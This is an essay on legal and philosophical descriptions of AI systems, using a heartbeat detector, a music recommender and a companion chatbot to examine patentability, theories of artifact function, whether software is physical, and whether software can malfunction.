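# Abstract and functional descriptions of AI systems in law, and which rules follow from each

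## What an AI system consists of and the two ways law describes it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a piece of software, usually built around a neural network, that takes in data such as a heart signal or a typed sentence and produces a prediction, a recommendation or a reply. Lawyers describe such a system either abstractly, as mathematics, instructions or information considered apart from any machine that runs it, or functionally, as a made thing with a purpose and with effects in the world. Both descriptions can be accurate, and many legal rules depend on which one a court or regulator starts from.

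Seven bodies of law are relevant here. Patent law gives inventors a temporary monopoly, but in Europe it excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". Safety approval rules bar the sale of certain products, including some medical devices, until the maker has shown that they meet set requirements. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Free speech law limits a government's power to stop people from publishing, and programmers have argued that it protects code. Export control requires a licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave a country. Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so it matters whether a trained network contains such a copy. Data protection law puts duties on anyone who keeps or uses information about identifiable people.

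### Three example systems

Three systems make useful test cases, because these rules fall on them differently.

A heartbeat detector reads the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) from a sensor on the body, and a network labels each beat regular or irregular. *Let the heart rule AI and medtech*, an article by the patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk, describes a European appeal over a monitor of this kind. The monitor's network compared numbers representing the ECG with a region of values typical of irregular beats. The appeal board decided the case in May 2010, nearly 14 years after the inventors applied for their patent.

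The music recommender comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a judgment on whether a company could patent such a system. It suggests tracks that feel alike to a listener. The developers start with pairs of tracks that people have described in words, such as happy and exciting for one and sad and relaxing for the other. A language-processing network turns each description into a list of coordinates, and the distance between the two lists measures how different the tracks seem to listeners. The recommender's own network produces coordinates for each track using only measurable properties such as tempo, tone and volume. Training adjusts this network until its distances match those from the descriptions as nearly as possible. The trained network can then place a new track by its sound alone, and the system recommends the tracks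 closest to it.

A companion chatbot talks with its user like a friend or partner and keeps the same character across conversations. It is built around a language model, a network that computes which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next. The chatbot produces only text, but people may confide in it, follow its advice or grow attached to it.

### From the architecture to the service

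Each of these systems has several layers, and a legal rule can apply to any of them. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definitions of "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system adds an interface to the outside world and the configuration that holds the parts together. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act draws a similar distinction, although the exact boundary between model and system remains open to dispute.

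The architecture is the plan of the calculation. It specifies how many artificial neurons there are, how they connect and what operation each one performs. "Transformer", the name of the design behind most chatbots, covers a family of such plans, so describing a particular model's architecture requires the full specification. That specification does not include the values of the weights, which are the numbers used in the calculation. Developers find these values by training, which means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

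Developers store the weights in a file. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion weights, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone with the file can skip the training. *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI* (2024), an earlier Court of Appeal judgment in the recommender case, explains that an engineer can take the weights out of one trained network and load them into another with the same layout, which will then perform the same task. This makes a weights file worth stealing, and it is why a government might want to restrict its export.

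Weights stored in a file on a disk do nothing until a chip loads them and uses them to process an input. The running process produces intermediate results, which engineers call activations, that disappear when the calculation ends. Sun and colleagues count neither the activations nor the user's input as part of the model.

An AI system also has parts other than the model. The heartbeat detector needs its sensor and some way of raising an alarm. The chatbot has a chat window, perhaps a database from which it retrieves facts, and a system prompt, which is a standing text instruction that the developer places before whatever the user types. Under Sun and colleagues' test, none of these parts belong to the model because they do not consist of trained parameters. A filter that blocks certain replies may or may not belong to the model, since some filters are hand-written rules and others are trained.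 Because the system prompt is outside the model, the developer of a companion chatbot can change the character's personality by rewriting the prompt, without altering the model's weights.

The last part is the service, which gives a customer access to the system through an account, with updates and servers that belong to someone else. One model can support several services. A heartbeat detector may reach the patient as a self-contained device, whereas the user of an online chatbot never receives the model's weights.

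### One neuron, worked by hand

The arithmetic at the bottom of all this is simple. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together with a further number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function, a curve that turns the total into the neuron's output. For two inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Suppose a neuron in the heartbeat detector receives two measurements of a beat, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how early it came (x₁ = 0.6) and how unusual its shape is (x₂ = 0.5). If the weights are 3 and 2 and the bias is −2, the total is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.8. A common activation function, the sigmoid, converts any total into a number between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−total), which here gives about 0.69. If the designers treat anything above 0.5 as irregular, the detector flags this beat.

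Training adjusts these same numbers. If a cardiologist has marked the beat as irregular, the target is 1 and the error is 0.31. A small correction might move the weights to 3.2 and 2.2 and the bias to −1.7, which raises the output to 0.79. Repeating this over many thousands of beats, with many neurons feeding their outputs to one another in layers, produces a trained network. The developers then freeze the weights and put the network to use.

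The calculation does not require a computer. A person can do it in about a minute with a pencil and a table of exponentials. An ordinary processor stores the weights in memory as digits, and a program directs it to fetch them, multiply and add. A fixed circuit can do it without digits. Two voltages represent the inputs, and each drives a current through a resistor. A lower resistance lets through a larger current, so the choice of resistor sets the weight. The currents add up where the wires meet, a constant opposing current supplies the negative bias, and a transistor stage whose output levels off at both ends supplies the curve.

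One network can run on many physically different machines, which philosophers call multiple realisation. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that because the same network can run on a conventional computer, a reconfigurable chip or purpose-built hardware, it cannot be any of those things, and called it "an abstract entity". The court applied this view even to what it called the extreme case, a network whose frozen weights are part of a circuit that a factory can copy.

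That case now exists. On 20 February 2026, nine days after the judgment, Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the Canadian start-up Taalas had announced its first product, a chip with Meta's model built into it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* says the company casts the model into the chip instead of running it as software. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic offers the chip's output through a chatbot demonstration and a service that other developers' programs can call.

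The Supreme Court relied on an expert's statement that software and hardware versions of a network produce the same outputs. That holds only if the weights carry over exactly. Bajic writes that the chip stores its weights in three and six bits, and concedes some loss of quality. Three bits allow only eight different values, so many weights have to move to the nearest available one, and the hard-wired chip strictly runs a close variant of Meta's network. In the single-neuron example, a circuit that could hold only whole numbers would round the corrected weights of 3.2 and 2.2 back to 3 and 2 and the bias back to −2, and the output would drop from 0.79 to 0.69.

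### The two framings, and two contrasts inside them

Both framings describe the heartbeat network accurately. In the abstract framing, it maps a list of numbers to a number between 0 and 1 using weighted addition and a fixed curve. In the functional framing, it picks out irregular heartbeats so that a monitor can warn the patient.

Neither the abstract sentence nor the functional one implies the other. If the neuron's two inputs were relabeled as the tempo and volume of a song, the arithmetic would still give 0.69 and the abstract sentence would stay the same, but the number would be a coordinate in a music recommender. A monitor that used a few hand-written rules instead of a neural network could also pick out irregular beats, and the functional sentence would be true of it with "program" in place of "network".

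The European Patent Office (EPO) has described AI both abstractly and by function in a single passage. Its 2018 guidance, quoted in Kluwer Patent Blog's *EPO guidelines on patentability of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2018), described AI models and algorithms as "per se of an abstract mathematical nature". It then gave a network that identifies irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor as an example of a technical contribution, which counts towards a patent. Similarly, the *Mathematical methods* chapter of the EPO's examination guidelines excludes a standard signal-processing calculation on abstract data, with no machine specified, as mathematics, but treats an automated medical diagnosis from physiological measurements as a technical contribution.

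Setting "abstract" against "functional" merges two contrasts. One is between abstract things, such as a calculation, and physical things, such as a chip. The other is between a thing's structure, how it is put together, and its purpose, what it is for. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, takes the second contrast from the philosopher Peter Kroes, who wrote that technical artifacts (physical objects that people make for practical ends) have a "dual nature". Kroes meant material structure, but Ratti also counts the virtual parts of an AI system, such as data sets and algorithms, as structure. Ratti divides purpose into tasks, such as classifying or predicting, and the goals in the world that those tasks serve, such as deciding on a mortgage application. Combining the two contrasts gives four descriptions of the heartbeat detector.

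| | Abstract | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure** | Weights, biases and an activation function | Resistors, transistors and wires |
| **Purpose** | Sorting measurements into regular and irregular | Warning a patient whose heartbeat has become irregular |

People who call AI "abstract" are usually thinking of the weights and biases, and people who call it "functional" are thinking of the patient. The other two cells are easy to overlook, but the recommender case shows why they matter. The UK Supreme Court classed the network as abstract but defined it by what it makes a machine do. In its view, the network is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result, and is therefore a computer program. The court also defined the computer, which is physical, by its function, and held that the technology inside was irrelevant. So something defined by its function can be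 either abstract or physical. Two years earlier, the Court of Appeal had called the same network a machine.

Functional definitions have their own difficulties. The Court of Appeal described a computer as a machine that processes information. The Supreme Court found this too broad because it would include smoke detectors and old jukeboxes. In its view, a computer must perform computations. Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours*, a legal commentary on the litigation, objects to the functional view of a computer more generally, arguing that it departs from established computer science concepts such as the stored-program computer, a machine that keeps its instructions in memory.

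The word "function" adds to the confusion because it has two senses. In mathematics, a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and two professional bodies that intervened in the Supreme Court argued that a neural network is akin to one. The neuron above is a function in this sense however it is used. A function can also be a purpose, and the neuron has the function of detecting irregular heartbeats only because someone designed it or used it for that purpose. Suppose an insurer bought the detector and ran it on customers' ECGs to set their premiums. The weights and the task of sorting beats would be the same, but the goal would be different. Philosophers dispute whether a use the designers never intended can become part of what a thing is for.

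## How philosophers say what a made thing is for

How made things get their functions determines whether setting premiums can become part of what the insurer's heartbeat detector is for. Philosophers of technology have several rival theories about this. The theories mostly lead to the same answer for a corkscrew, but to different answers for a language model whose developer had no single use in mind.

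### A physical structure with a purpose

Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, started a research programme called "The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts". In *Reply to Critics* (2002), they describe a technical artifact as a designed physical structure that realises a function, which depends on the intentions of designers and users. Engineers need to describe both the structure and the function. They choose the resistors in a heartbeat detector because of what the detector is for, and they explain how it warns a patient by pointing to the resistors. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), which adapts the theory to digital products, reports Kroes's view that an object without its function is no longer a technical artifact, and that a purely functional description leaves the structure as a black box.

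Kroes and Meijers limit the theory to things that engineers make. They exclude social artifacts such as money because people can understand much of what money is while ignoring its physical properties, which they can't do with a car engine. Software is hard to classify because people disagree about whether it is a physical thing at all.

Another philosopher, Baird, had proposed a simpler notion of function, on which a device's function is just its reliable pairing of inputs with outputs, as in mathematics. Kroes and Meijers reject this for reasons that apply to neural networks. Every physical system pairs inputs with outputs in endless ways, and the definition gives no way to pick out the pairing that matters. It also rules out failure, because if a device's function is whatever it outputs, a detector that flags a healthy heartbeat has done what it is for. Counting only the outputs people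 want would bring purpose back into the definition. Kroes and Meijers conclude that a list of inputs and outputs describes a thing's structure. In these terms, the professional bodies that compared a neural network to a mathematical function before the UK Supreme Court were describing its structure and leaving open what it was for.

### Intention, causal role and history

If functions depend on intentions, a theory of function must still specify whose intentions count and whether anything else matters. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, set four tests for such a theory. It should distinguish a thing's lasting, proper functions from passing, accidental ones, allow for malfunction, require some support for the claim that a thing has a given function, and assign sensible functions to new inventions.

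The simplest theory is that a thing is for whatever someone intends it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* attributes a version of it to Karen Neander, who holds that an object has a function if a designer hopes it will have some effect and selects it for that purpose. On this theory, someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function. Likewise, the insurer gives the detector a pricing function as soon as it decides to use the detector that way, even if irregular heartbeats turn out not to predict insurance claims. The theory easily accounts for the functions of new inventions, but it does not require any reason to think the thing will work, and it has difficulty distinguishing what a thing is for from what somebody once did with it.

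In Robert Cummins's theory, a part's function is roughly the causal contribution it makes to a larger system, whatever anyone intended. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter, which has its function because of its role in an email system. The heartbeat network's function is likewise to sort beats, because the monitor needs the sorting to warn the patient. Inside the insurer's pricing software, the same network's function is to help set premiums. A language model has a function in every product built around it, but a weights file that nobody has loaded has no function.

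But the heartbeat network also warms the chip and drains the battery, and these are causal contributions too. Houkes and Vermaas point out that if people's intentions decide which contribution matters, the same questions about intentions arise as before. Cummins's theory also has trouble accounting for failure. A detector that misses every irregular beat contributes nothing to warning anyone, so the theory implies that warning was never its function.

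Ruth Millikan instead bases a thing's function on its history. A thing has a direct proper function when earlier things of its kind had some effect and people kept reproducing the kind because of that effect. A can opener, even a broken one, is for opening cans because its predecessors opened them. Millikan adds derived proper functions to cover new inventions, using the example of a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever shown. The shade is for camouflage even though it has no history, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings. Similarly, the function of an intention is to produce something that serves a purpose, and the product gets that purpose from the intention even if it never works.

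The first network built to detect irregular heartbeats would therefore get its function from its designers' intention. Later copies would also get it from their history, provided the maker kept producing the network because it caught irregular beats. A general-purpose language model's function is harder to identify from its history. Companies keep running copies because customers pay for program code, translations, essays and companionship, so no single effect explains the copying.

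The words that a model produces may have functions of their own. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's theory to them. On this theory, words have functions because people have long repeated them for certain effects. The paper argues that a model's words belong to this history because training captured the factors that lead people to repeat them. An ant that happens to trace a word has no such connection to the history. If this is right, a chatbot's words of comfort could have their ordinary function even if nobody had settled what the chatbot was for.

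Beth Preston recognizes two kinds of function, one based on a thing's history and the other on its causal role. A plate's proper function is to hold food, because that is why people keep making plates. Its uses as a saucer under a potted plant or a weight for pressing tofu are system functions. The insurer's use of the detector would also be a system function, and would become a proper function only if manufacturers began making detectors because insurers wanted them for pricing. Preston leaves out Millikan's derived functions, so in Preston's account a prototype that does not yet work has no function at all. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to classify a product before its first sale, when it has no history to examine.

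### Use plans and justified beliefs

Houkes and Vermaas, who worked in the Delft programme, begin with the use plan, a series of considered actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involve handling objects. A plan for making coffee includes putting water in the pot and grounds in the filter, and the pot and the grounds each have a role in it. *Developing plans of use* contrasts this approach with the usual picture of engineering, in which designers turn a required function into a description of a physical object. On the use-plan account, designers turn a goal into a plan for reaching it, which may not require designing a new object.

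Functions then depend on plans. According to Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, a person is justified in ascribing a physical capacity to an object as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if three conditions hold:

- The person believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of it.
- The person can justify these beliefs from some body of evidence or reasoning.
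- The person has passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds the beliefs.

The conditions draw in turn on theories of intention, causal role and evolution, and Houkes and Vermaas call the result the ICE theory.

For the heartbeat detector, the plan is to attach the sensor, switch on the monitor and get help when the alarm sounds. The designers believe that the network can pick out irregular beats and that patients get help in time partly because it does. They can support this with tests on recordings labelled by cardiologists, and they pass the plan on in a manual. A doctor who reads the manual can rely on the designers' word. Draining the battery is not one of the network's functions, because it does not contribute to the plan's success.

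The insurer has made a new plan for an existing object, and Houkes and Vermaas use "designer" broadly enough to include the insurer. They count Alexander Graham Bell as a designer of the telephone, along with parents who later used one to listen in on a sleeping child. Still, the insurer needs its own evidence, because the manufacturer's tests show that the network recognises irregular beats, but not whether people with irregular beats make more claims.

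An object can have more than one function in this way. Manufacturers sell aspirin both as a painkiller, to be taken occasionally in a high dose, and as protection against blood clots, to be taken daily in a low dose. These two uses of the same tablet involve different goals and actions. To avoid giving objects unlimited functions, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish proper use from other uses. Proper use follows a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers made the plan. People sometimes open paint cans with a screwdriver, but that is not its proper use.

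A general-purpose language model resembles the phones and electronic organisers with ever more features that they describe. They say such devices have a part in many definite plans, or clearly in none, and that their "context of use is very open-ended". The model's developer may supply little more than an instruction to type something and read the reply. A company that builds a companion chatbot on the model supplies a fuller plan, in which the user returns daily, confides in a character and feels less lonely. If the company has no evidence that users do feel less lonely, it is not justified in ascribing that function to the chatbot, whatever it promises in its advertisements. A user who works out another use and tells nobody does not meet the third condition either.

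### Designers, training objectives and users

A network's training objective is the score that developers adjust the network to improve. It may seem a more reliable guide to the network's function than anyone's intentions, because it is exact and recorded. Many people therefore describe language models as "just next-token predictors".

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that describing a language model as a next-word predictor stops at an arbitrary point. At a lower level, one could call it a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic. People call it a word predictor instead because developers adjusted the arithmetic to predict the next word. But developers usually train the model further, often using people's ratings, so that it answers questions, gives advice or tells jokes. If adjusting the model towards a target made it a word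 predictor, further adjustment can make it an adviser. The label affects what people demand of the model, because an adviser has to meet standards that a word predictor does not.

Grzankowski and colleagues use two household products to illustrate the rule that a new use creates a new function only if someone redevelops the thing for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, which made it a toy. WD-40 was developed to drive water out of machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer, because there is little evidence that its maker has reworked the formula for lubricating.

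The verdict on WD-40 is open to challenge. If the company keeps making it partly because people buy it as a lubricant, Millikan's theory suggests that lubricating is a proper function, even though the formula has stayed the same. Under the ICE theory, lubricating is a function relative to a plan that many people share and can support with evidence. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) reports that the legal philosopher Ehrenberg draws a similar distinction between design function and use function. It notes that even philosophers who more or less equate a thing's proper function with its design function accept that use can come to determine proper function over time.

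The disagreement matters for companion chatbots. Suppose a company makes one by writing a system prompt for another firm's model. The weights don't change, so by the Play-Doh rule the model gains no new function. But the company developed the system, including the prompt, for companionship. If it then retrains the model on conversations that users rated as comforting, the model's function changes too.

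The training objective by itself is a poor guide to purpose, even for the heartbeat detector. Suppose 10 beats in every 1,000 are irregular and training rewards only the share of beats labelled correctly. A network that labels every beat regular scores 99 percent but never gives a warning. Developers avoid this by giving missed irregular beats more weight in the score, which they know to do only because they already have a purpose in mind. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) makes the general point that training objectives, deployment objectives, an institution's objectives and users' intentions may all differ within one AI system.

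When nobody planned a single use, each source of function has a drawback. If function comes from the designers, a general-purpose model is for whatever its developer wrote down, perhaps "responding to text". Almost any fluent reply does that, and someone who relied on the model for drug doses was using it outside its function. The developer can also narrow the function by rewriting a document. If function comes from the training objective, it is precise but unhelpful, because dangerous advice in likely-sounding English counts as success. If function comes from users, the model has as many functions as people find uses for it, including eccentric ones, harmful ones and ones beyond what it can do.

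The ICE theory is the best at handling this last difficulty. Under it, users can create functions, but only if they have evidence and share the plan. The theory gives an answer for each use of a language model, which is usually what a legal rule needs. It gives no overall answer to what a language model is for, and I doubt that one exists.

Some philosophers consider a made thing's setting as well as its use. Ferrario sorts AI systems by "techno-function", the technical capability that designers intend them to provide, such as predicting credit risk. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) holds that two systems with the same techno-function may be different artifacts if they operate in social contexts with different norms. The hospital's detector and the insurer's both sort heartbeats, but a false alarm from the hospital's causes a patient some worry,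 while one from the insurer's raises the patient's premium.

### Objections to the dual-nature view

In *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, Carl Mitcham (2002) asked whether the Delft programme merely extends Descartes's division between mind and body, and so inherits the objections to that division. Mitcham also asked why artifacts should have only two natures, when they have physical, chemical and structural characteristics as well as uses and intentions. He suspected that designing and using a tool differs from designing and using a computer.

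Kroes and Meijers reply that they are not asking whether purposes ultimately reduce to physics. Engineers work with both descriptions and need to connect them either way. This answer is good enough for classification, since a regulator looking at a heartbeat detector also needs both descriptions. On the number of natures, they say the basic divide is between properties that depend on intentions and properties that do not. They accept that engineered artifacts may need further subdivision, so their reply does not refute Mitcham's point about computers.

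Their list of properties that depend on intentions includes function, cultural meaning and aesthetic qualities. Later work in the programme concentrated on function, and Vaesen (2011) objects to that in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*. People want many things from an artifact besides its function. When W&T Avery redesigned a shop scale in the 1980s, it cut the main components from eight to four. The new scale did the same job and was easier to manufacture.

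Vaesen's most telling example is the Tricho System of the 1920s, which removed unwanted hair by exposing the face to X-rays for four minutes at a time, often weekly for months. It worked, but it also caused skin cancer. A defender of function might answer that the real function of such a device is *safe* hair removal. Vaesen replies that the Tricho System and a modern razor would then have different functions, and since each is good at its own, nobody could call the razor better on that basis. The description would also have to list everything else a razor should not do, such as electrocute its user. Vaesen admits that a more detailed function description could include some matters of performance, but prefers to keep function broad and record the rest separately. That seems right for AI systems. A companion chatbot may provide company very well while making some users dependent on it, and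 a statement of its function would not reveal the harm.

Andrés Vaccari argues in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology* (2011) that the programme neglects the material side of artifacts. He argues that the ICE theory is only about beliefs. It explains when people may say that a thing has a function, and the thing itself matters only as a limit on what they can reasonably believe. Yet technologies often develop in ways that nobody intended. Text messaging, for instance, started as a side feature of mobile phones.

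Vermaas partly replies in a later version of the theory, which Vaccari quotes. This version replaces the beliefs with facts, so the object must actually have the capacity, and the capacity must contribute to the plan's success. The designers must still have selected the object for that capacity and communicated the plan. Vaccari answers that designers select an object only because they believe it has the capacity. For trained networks, the selection requirement is the bigger problem. Developers often learn what a language model can do by testing it after training, so it may have capacities that nobody chose. The ICE theory can treat such a capacity as a function only once someone builds a plan around it, but the capacity may be dangerous before then.

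Pablo Schyfter thinks the programme explains too little about where functions come from. *The bootstrapped artefact* (Schyfter 2009) asks readers to imagine similar pieces of metal. A group of people calls some of them waiter's corkscrews, uses only those to open wine and corrects anyone who does otherwise. On Schyfter's account, the metal would exist without the group but the corkscrews would not. This shared practice produces the function, so the function cannot explain the practice. Preston's view is similar, since people form the intention to make a plate only in a culture that already has plates.

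Schyfter also reports the opposing view of Marcel Scheele, a member of the Delft programme, who holds that social factors are "at best necessary, but not sufficient" to give a thing its function, because nobody creates its physical features by agreement. Scheele is right that shared practice has limits, since it cannot turn a network that is unable to distinguish one heartbeat from another into a heartbeat detector. But a language model can do so many things that its function depends less on its capacities and more on shared practice. If large numbers of people confide in a chatbot, recommend it for that purpose and criticise it for responding badly, they are treating emotional support as part of what it is for.

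### What to record when classifying a system

Philosophers still lack a broadly accepted account of function that covers both artifacts and living things, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. Someone classifying an AI system cannot wait for one. It is safer to record who ascribes the function, for which use, and on what evidence, since the theories depend on these facts. The entries below are illustrations.

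| | Heartbeat detector in a hospital | The same detector at an insurer | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ascribes the function** | The manufacturer, and doctors who rely on its manual | The insurer | The company that runs it, and users who recommend it to others |
| **For which use** | Warning a patient in time to get help | Setting premiums | Easing loneliness through daily conversation |
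| **On what evidence** | Tests against cardiologists' labels | Claims data, if the insurer has any | Studies of users' wellbeing, if any exist |
| **What someone changed for this use** | The network's training, the sensor and the alarm | Nothing in the detector | The system prompt, and perhaps the weights |

The record should say whether each entry concerns the model or the whole system, since the two can have different functions. Capacities found in testing and known harmful side effects need separate entries, because neither is a function but both may matter legally. Each entry also needs a date, because a use that starts among customers may later guide the developer's next round of training, and the developer can then no longer call it something that users merely happen to do.

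## Whether software is a physical thing and whether it can malfunction

Kroes and Meijers developed their dual-nature theory for physical objects, so it covers the sensor and alarm of a heartbeat detector. Whether it also covers the detector's network depends on what kind of thing software is. The answer affects what people can mean when they say a network has gone wrong, because something without physical parts cannot wear out.

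### What kind of thing software is

In 1978 the philosopher James Moor called the division between software and hardware a myth of computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that Moor held that every program exists in some physical form, even if only on paper. People can describe a program either as instructions or as a state of the thing that stores it, and where they draw the line between software and hardware depends on their job. A programmer may count machine code as hardware, while an engineer who wires programs into circuits may call parts of the circuit software. People could disagree in the same way about the Taalas chip, which has Meta's language model built into it.

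Peter Suber defined software in 1988 as any pattern that something could read and execute. He reasoned that every physical object has a definite structure, and that someone could invent a language in which that structure is a program. He concluded that hardware is software, and so is everything else. Irmak (2012) objects in *Software Is an Abstract Artifact* that this makes the skin of a coral snake and the flag of Angola software too, and that having a pattern is different from being one. The first objection is enough for legal purposes, since a regulator can't use a category that includes everything to decide which products a software rule covers.

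Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, separates the medium in which people describe software from the medium in which it runs. When a programmer writes c = a + b, a tool called a compiler turns this into three steps: copy a into a register (a small store inside the processor), add b to it, and copy the result to c. Another tool turns those steps into ones and zeros. All of this is still description. Early programmers then flipped a switch on the front of the machine for each digit, which put a memory element into one of two physical states. Colburn says text becomes mechanism at this point, because people had agreed to read one state as a one and the other as a zero. Today a loading program sets these states instead. *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)* (2019) also treats the bit as the link between abstract symbols and physical devices.

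Colburn calls software a "concrete abstraction". Irmak objects that nothing can be both in space and outside it. But the word "software" may have two uses, one for what programmers design and one for what is stored in a machine's memory, in which case no single object has to be both.

Irmak argues that software is an abstract artifact, which people create at a particular time but which has no location. Irmak reaches this view by ruling out alternatives. Windows 7 is not an execution of the program, because it still exists after a computer is switched off, and it is not a copy, because it survives when a disc breaks. A program is not its text, because the text can differ between the Windows and Mac versions of the same browser. Nor is it its algorithm, the procedure it follows, because an update can change the algorithm of the same program. Two programmers might also come up with the same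 algorithm independently, and Irmak would still count two programs, one perhaps a commercial product and the other a student's exercise.

On this view, a program ceases to exist only when its authors are gone, every copy is destroyed, nobody will ever run it again and nobody remembers it. Irmak's example is NIM, a computer game from 1951, which someone could plausibly rewrite from memory. A trained network is easier to lose, because the developers' survival does little to preserve it once every copy of its weights is gone. Nobody can memorise eight billion weights, and retraining would normally produce different ones because training usually starts from random values.

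It is hard to call software an artifact while denying that it is physical. The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artifacts requires someone to modify materials, although the entry also lists software as a possible artifact. If the materials are memory elements, as Colburn's account suggests, then the programmer modifies something physical.

Raymond Turner avoids this choice by examining how the stages of software development relate to one another. Suppose phone users want to block calls from call centres. A specification requires a list of blocked numbers, regular updates and a check on each incoming call. An algorithm meets the specification, source code expresses the algorithm, and the source code is translated into machine code, which a phone executes. Each stage sets a function for the next and supplies the structure for the one before. Structure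 therefore need not be physical, and the dual-nature theory can cover software.

Turner also explains that a description is a specification when people use it to judge whether the thing it describes is correct. A blueprint is a specification because the builder corrects the house if the two do not match, whereas a mapmaker corrects the map if it does not match the city. This difference matters for trained networks because they often come with performance figures that could be either kind of description.

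### What multiple realisation proves

The fact that one network can run on many different machines is the main reason for calling networks abstract. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The same heartbeat network can run on an ordinary processor and on a purpose-built circuit.
2. The processor and the circuit are different kinds of hardware.
3. If the network were identical with one kind of hardware, it could not run on the other.
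4. The network is therefore not identical with any one kind of hardware.
5. The network is therefore not physical.
6. The network therefore has no physical effects.

The argument is sound through step 4. Step 5 also requires the premise that anything that can take several physical forms is not physical, and ordinary tools count against that premise. A screwdriver can be a plain metal rod or have an electric motor, but each individual screwdriver is still a physical object.

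The mistake is confusing a type with its instances. The word "level" contains one type of letter e and two instances of it. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 monitors with the same weights, there is one type of network and 10,000 copies. Steps 1 to 4 concern the type, but only the copies can warm a chip or wake a nurse. Irmak describes a copy as a set of physical dispositions in a computer's parts, and an execution as the event in which those dispositions manifest. The UK Supreme Court's statement that a neural network is abstract is therefore most plausible as a claim about the type.

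Irmak hesitates to call software a type, because philosophers usually think types cannot change and software changes with every update. Counting each version of a network with frozen weights as a separate type avoids this problem. A companion chatbot can then remain the same product after retraining, as its users would probably say, and a regulator can still identify which version it tested.

The weights stored in the chip's memory are physical states of the chip, and they help explain why it responded to this beat and not the next. With different weights, the same chip might not have sounded the alarm. This counts against defending step 6 by saying that the effects belong to the chip and not to the network.

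One piece of hardware can also perform more than one computation. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If engineers read high as "true", the circuit computes "and". If they read low as "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so it computes "or". This further supports step 4, because physics alone does not settle which computation the circuit performs. It doesn't support step 6, because the voltages and anything they switch on are the same under either reading.

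### Why software might be unable to malfunction

If running copies are physical, it seems that they should be able to break. Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero argued in 2015 that, strictly speaking, they can't. They distinguish two ways in which an object can go wrong:

- **Dysfunction:** an object cannot do its job as well as people expect of objects of its type. A worn electrode that no longer picks up a heartbeat dysfunctions.
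- **Misfunction:** an object does its job but has a side effect that gives people a reason not to use it, and normal objects of its type do not have that side effect. An electrode that reads the heart well but burns the skin misfunctions.

A whole type misfunctions if its instances typically have such a side effect and a comparable type with the same function could avoid it.

Suppose the designers of a heart monitor want an alarm after 3 irregular beats, but a programmer types 30. Every copy of the program then waits for 30 beats, as instructed, so Floridi and colleagues would blame the programmer and not the copy. If a damaged memory chip turned a correct 3 into 30 in one monitor, they would blame the hardware. A copy of a program therefore cannot dysfunction, because any shortfall comes from either the design or the machine. It cannot misfunction either, because all copies share the same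 side effects.

A type of software can still misfunction compared with other software. A companion chatbot that makes users dependent on it would misfunction if a comparable chatbot could provide company without creating that dependence. Floridi and colleagues regard even this as malfunction only in a loose sense, because they trace it to a design error.

Software can still fail. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out and still gives a wrong result. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) gives a longer classification, in which malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts understand it, is only one kind of error. The dispute over whether software can malfunction is partly about blame, because if every failure that does not come from hardware is a design error,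 software engineers are responsible for more than the makers of other products.

Wybo Houkes, who helped develop the use-plan account, rejects this conclusion in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, written with Jeroen de Haas (De Haas and Houkes 2025). They argue that it assumes engineers have complete control over a machine's behaviour through the software they write, and that software is a self-contained unit. They reply that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many people and organisations help make and run it. Performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

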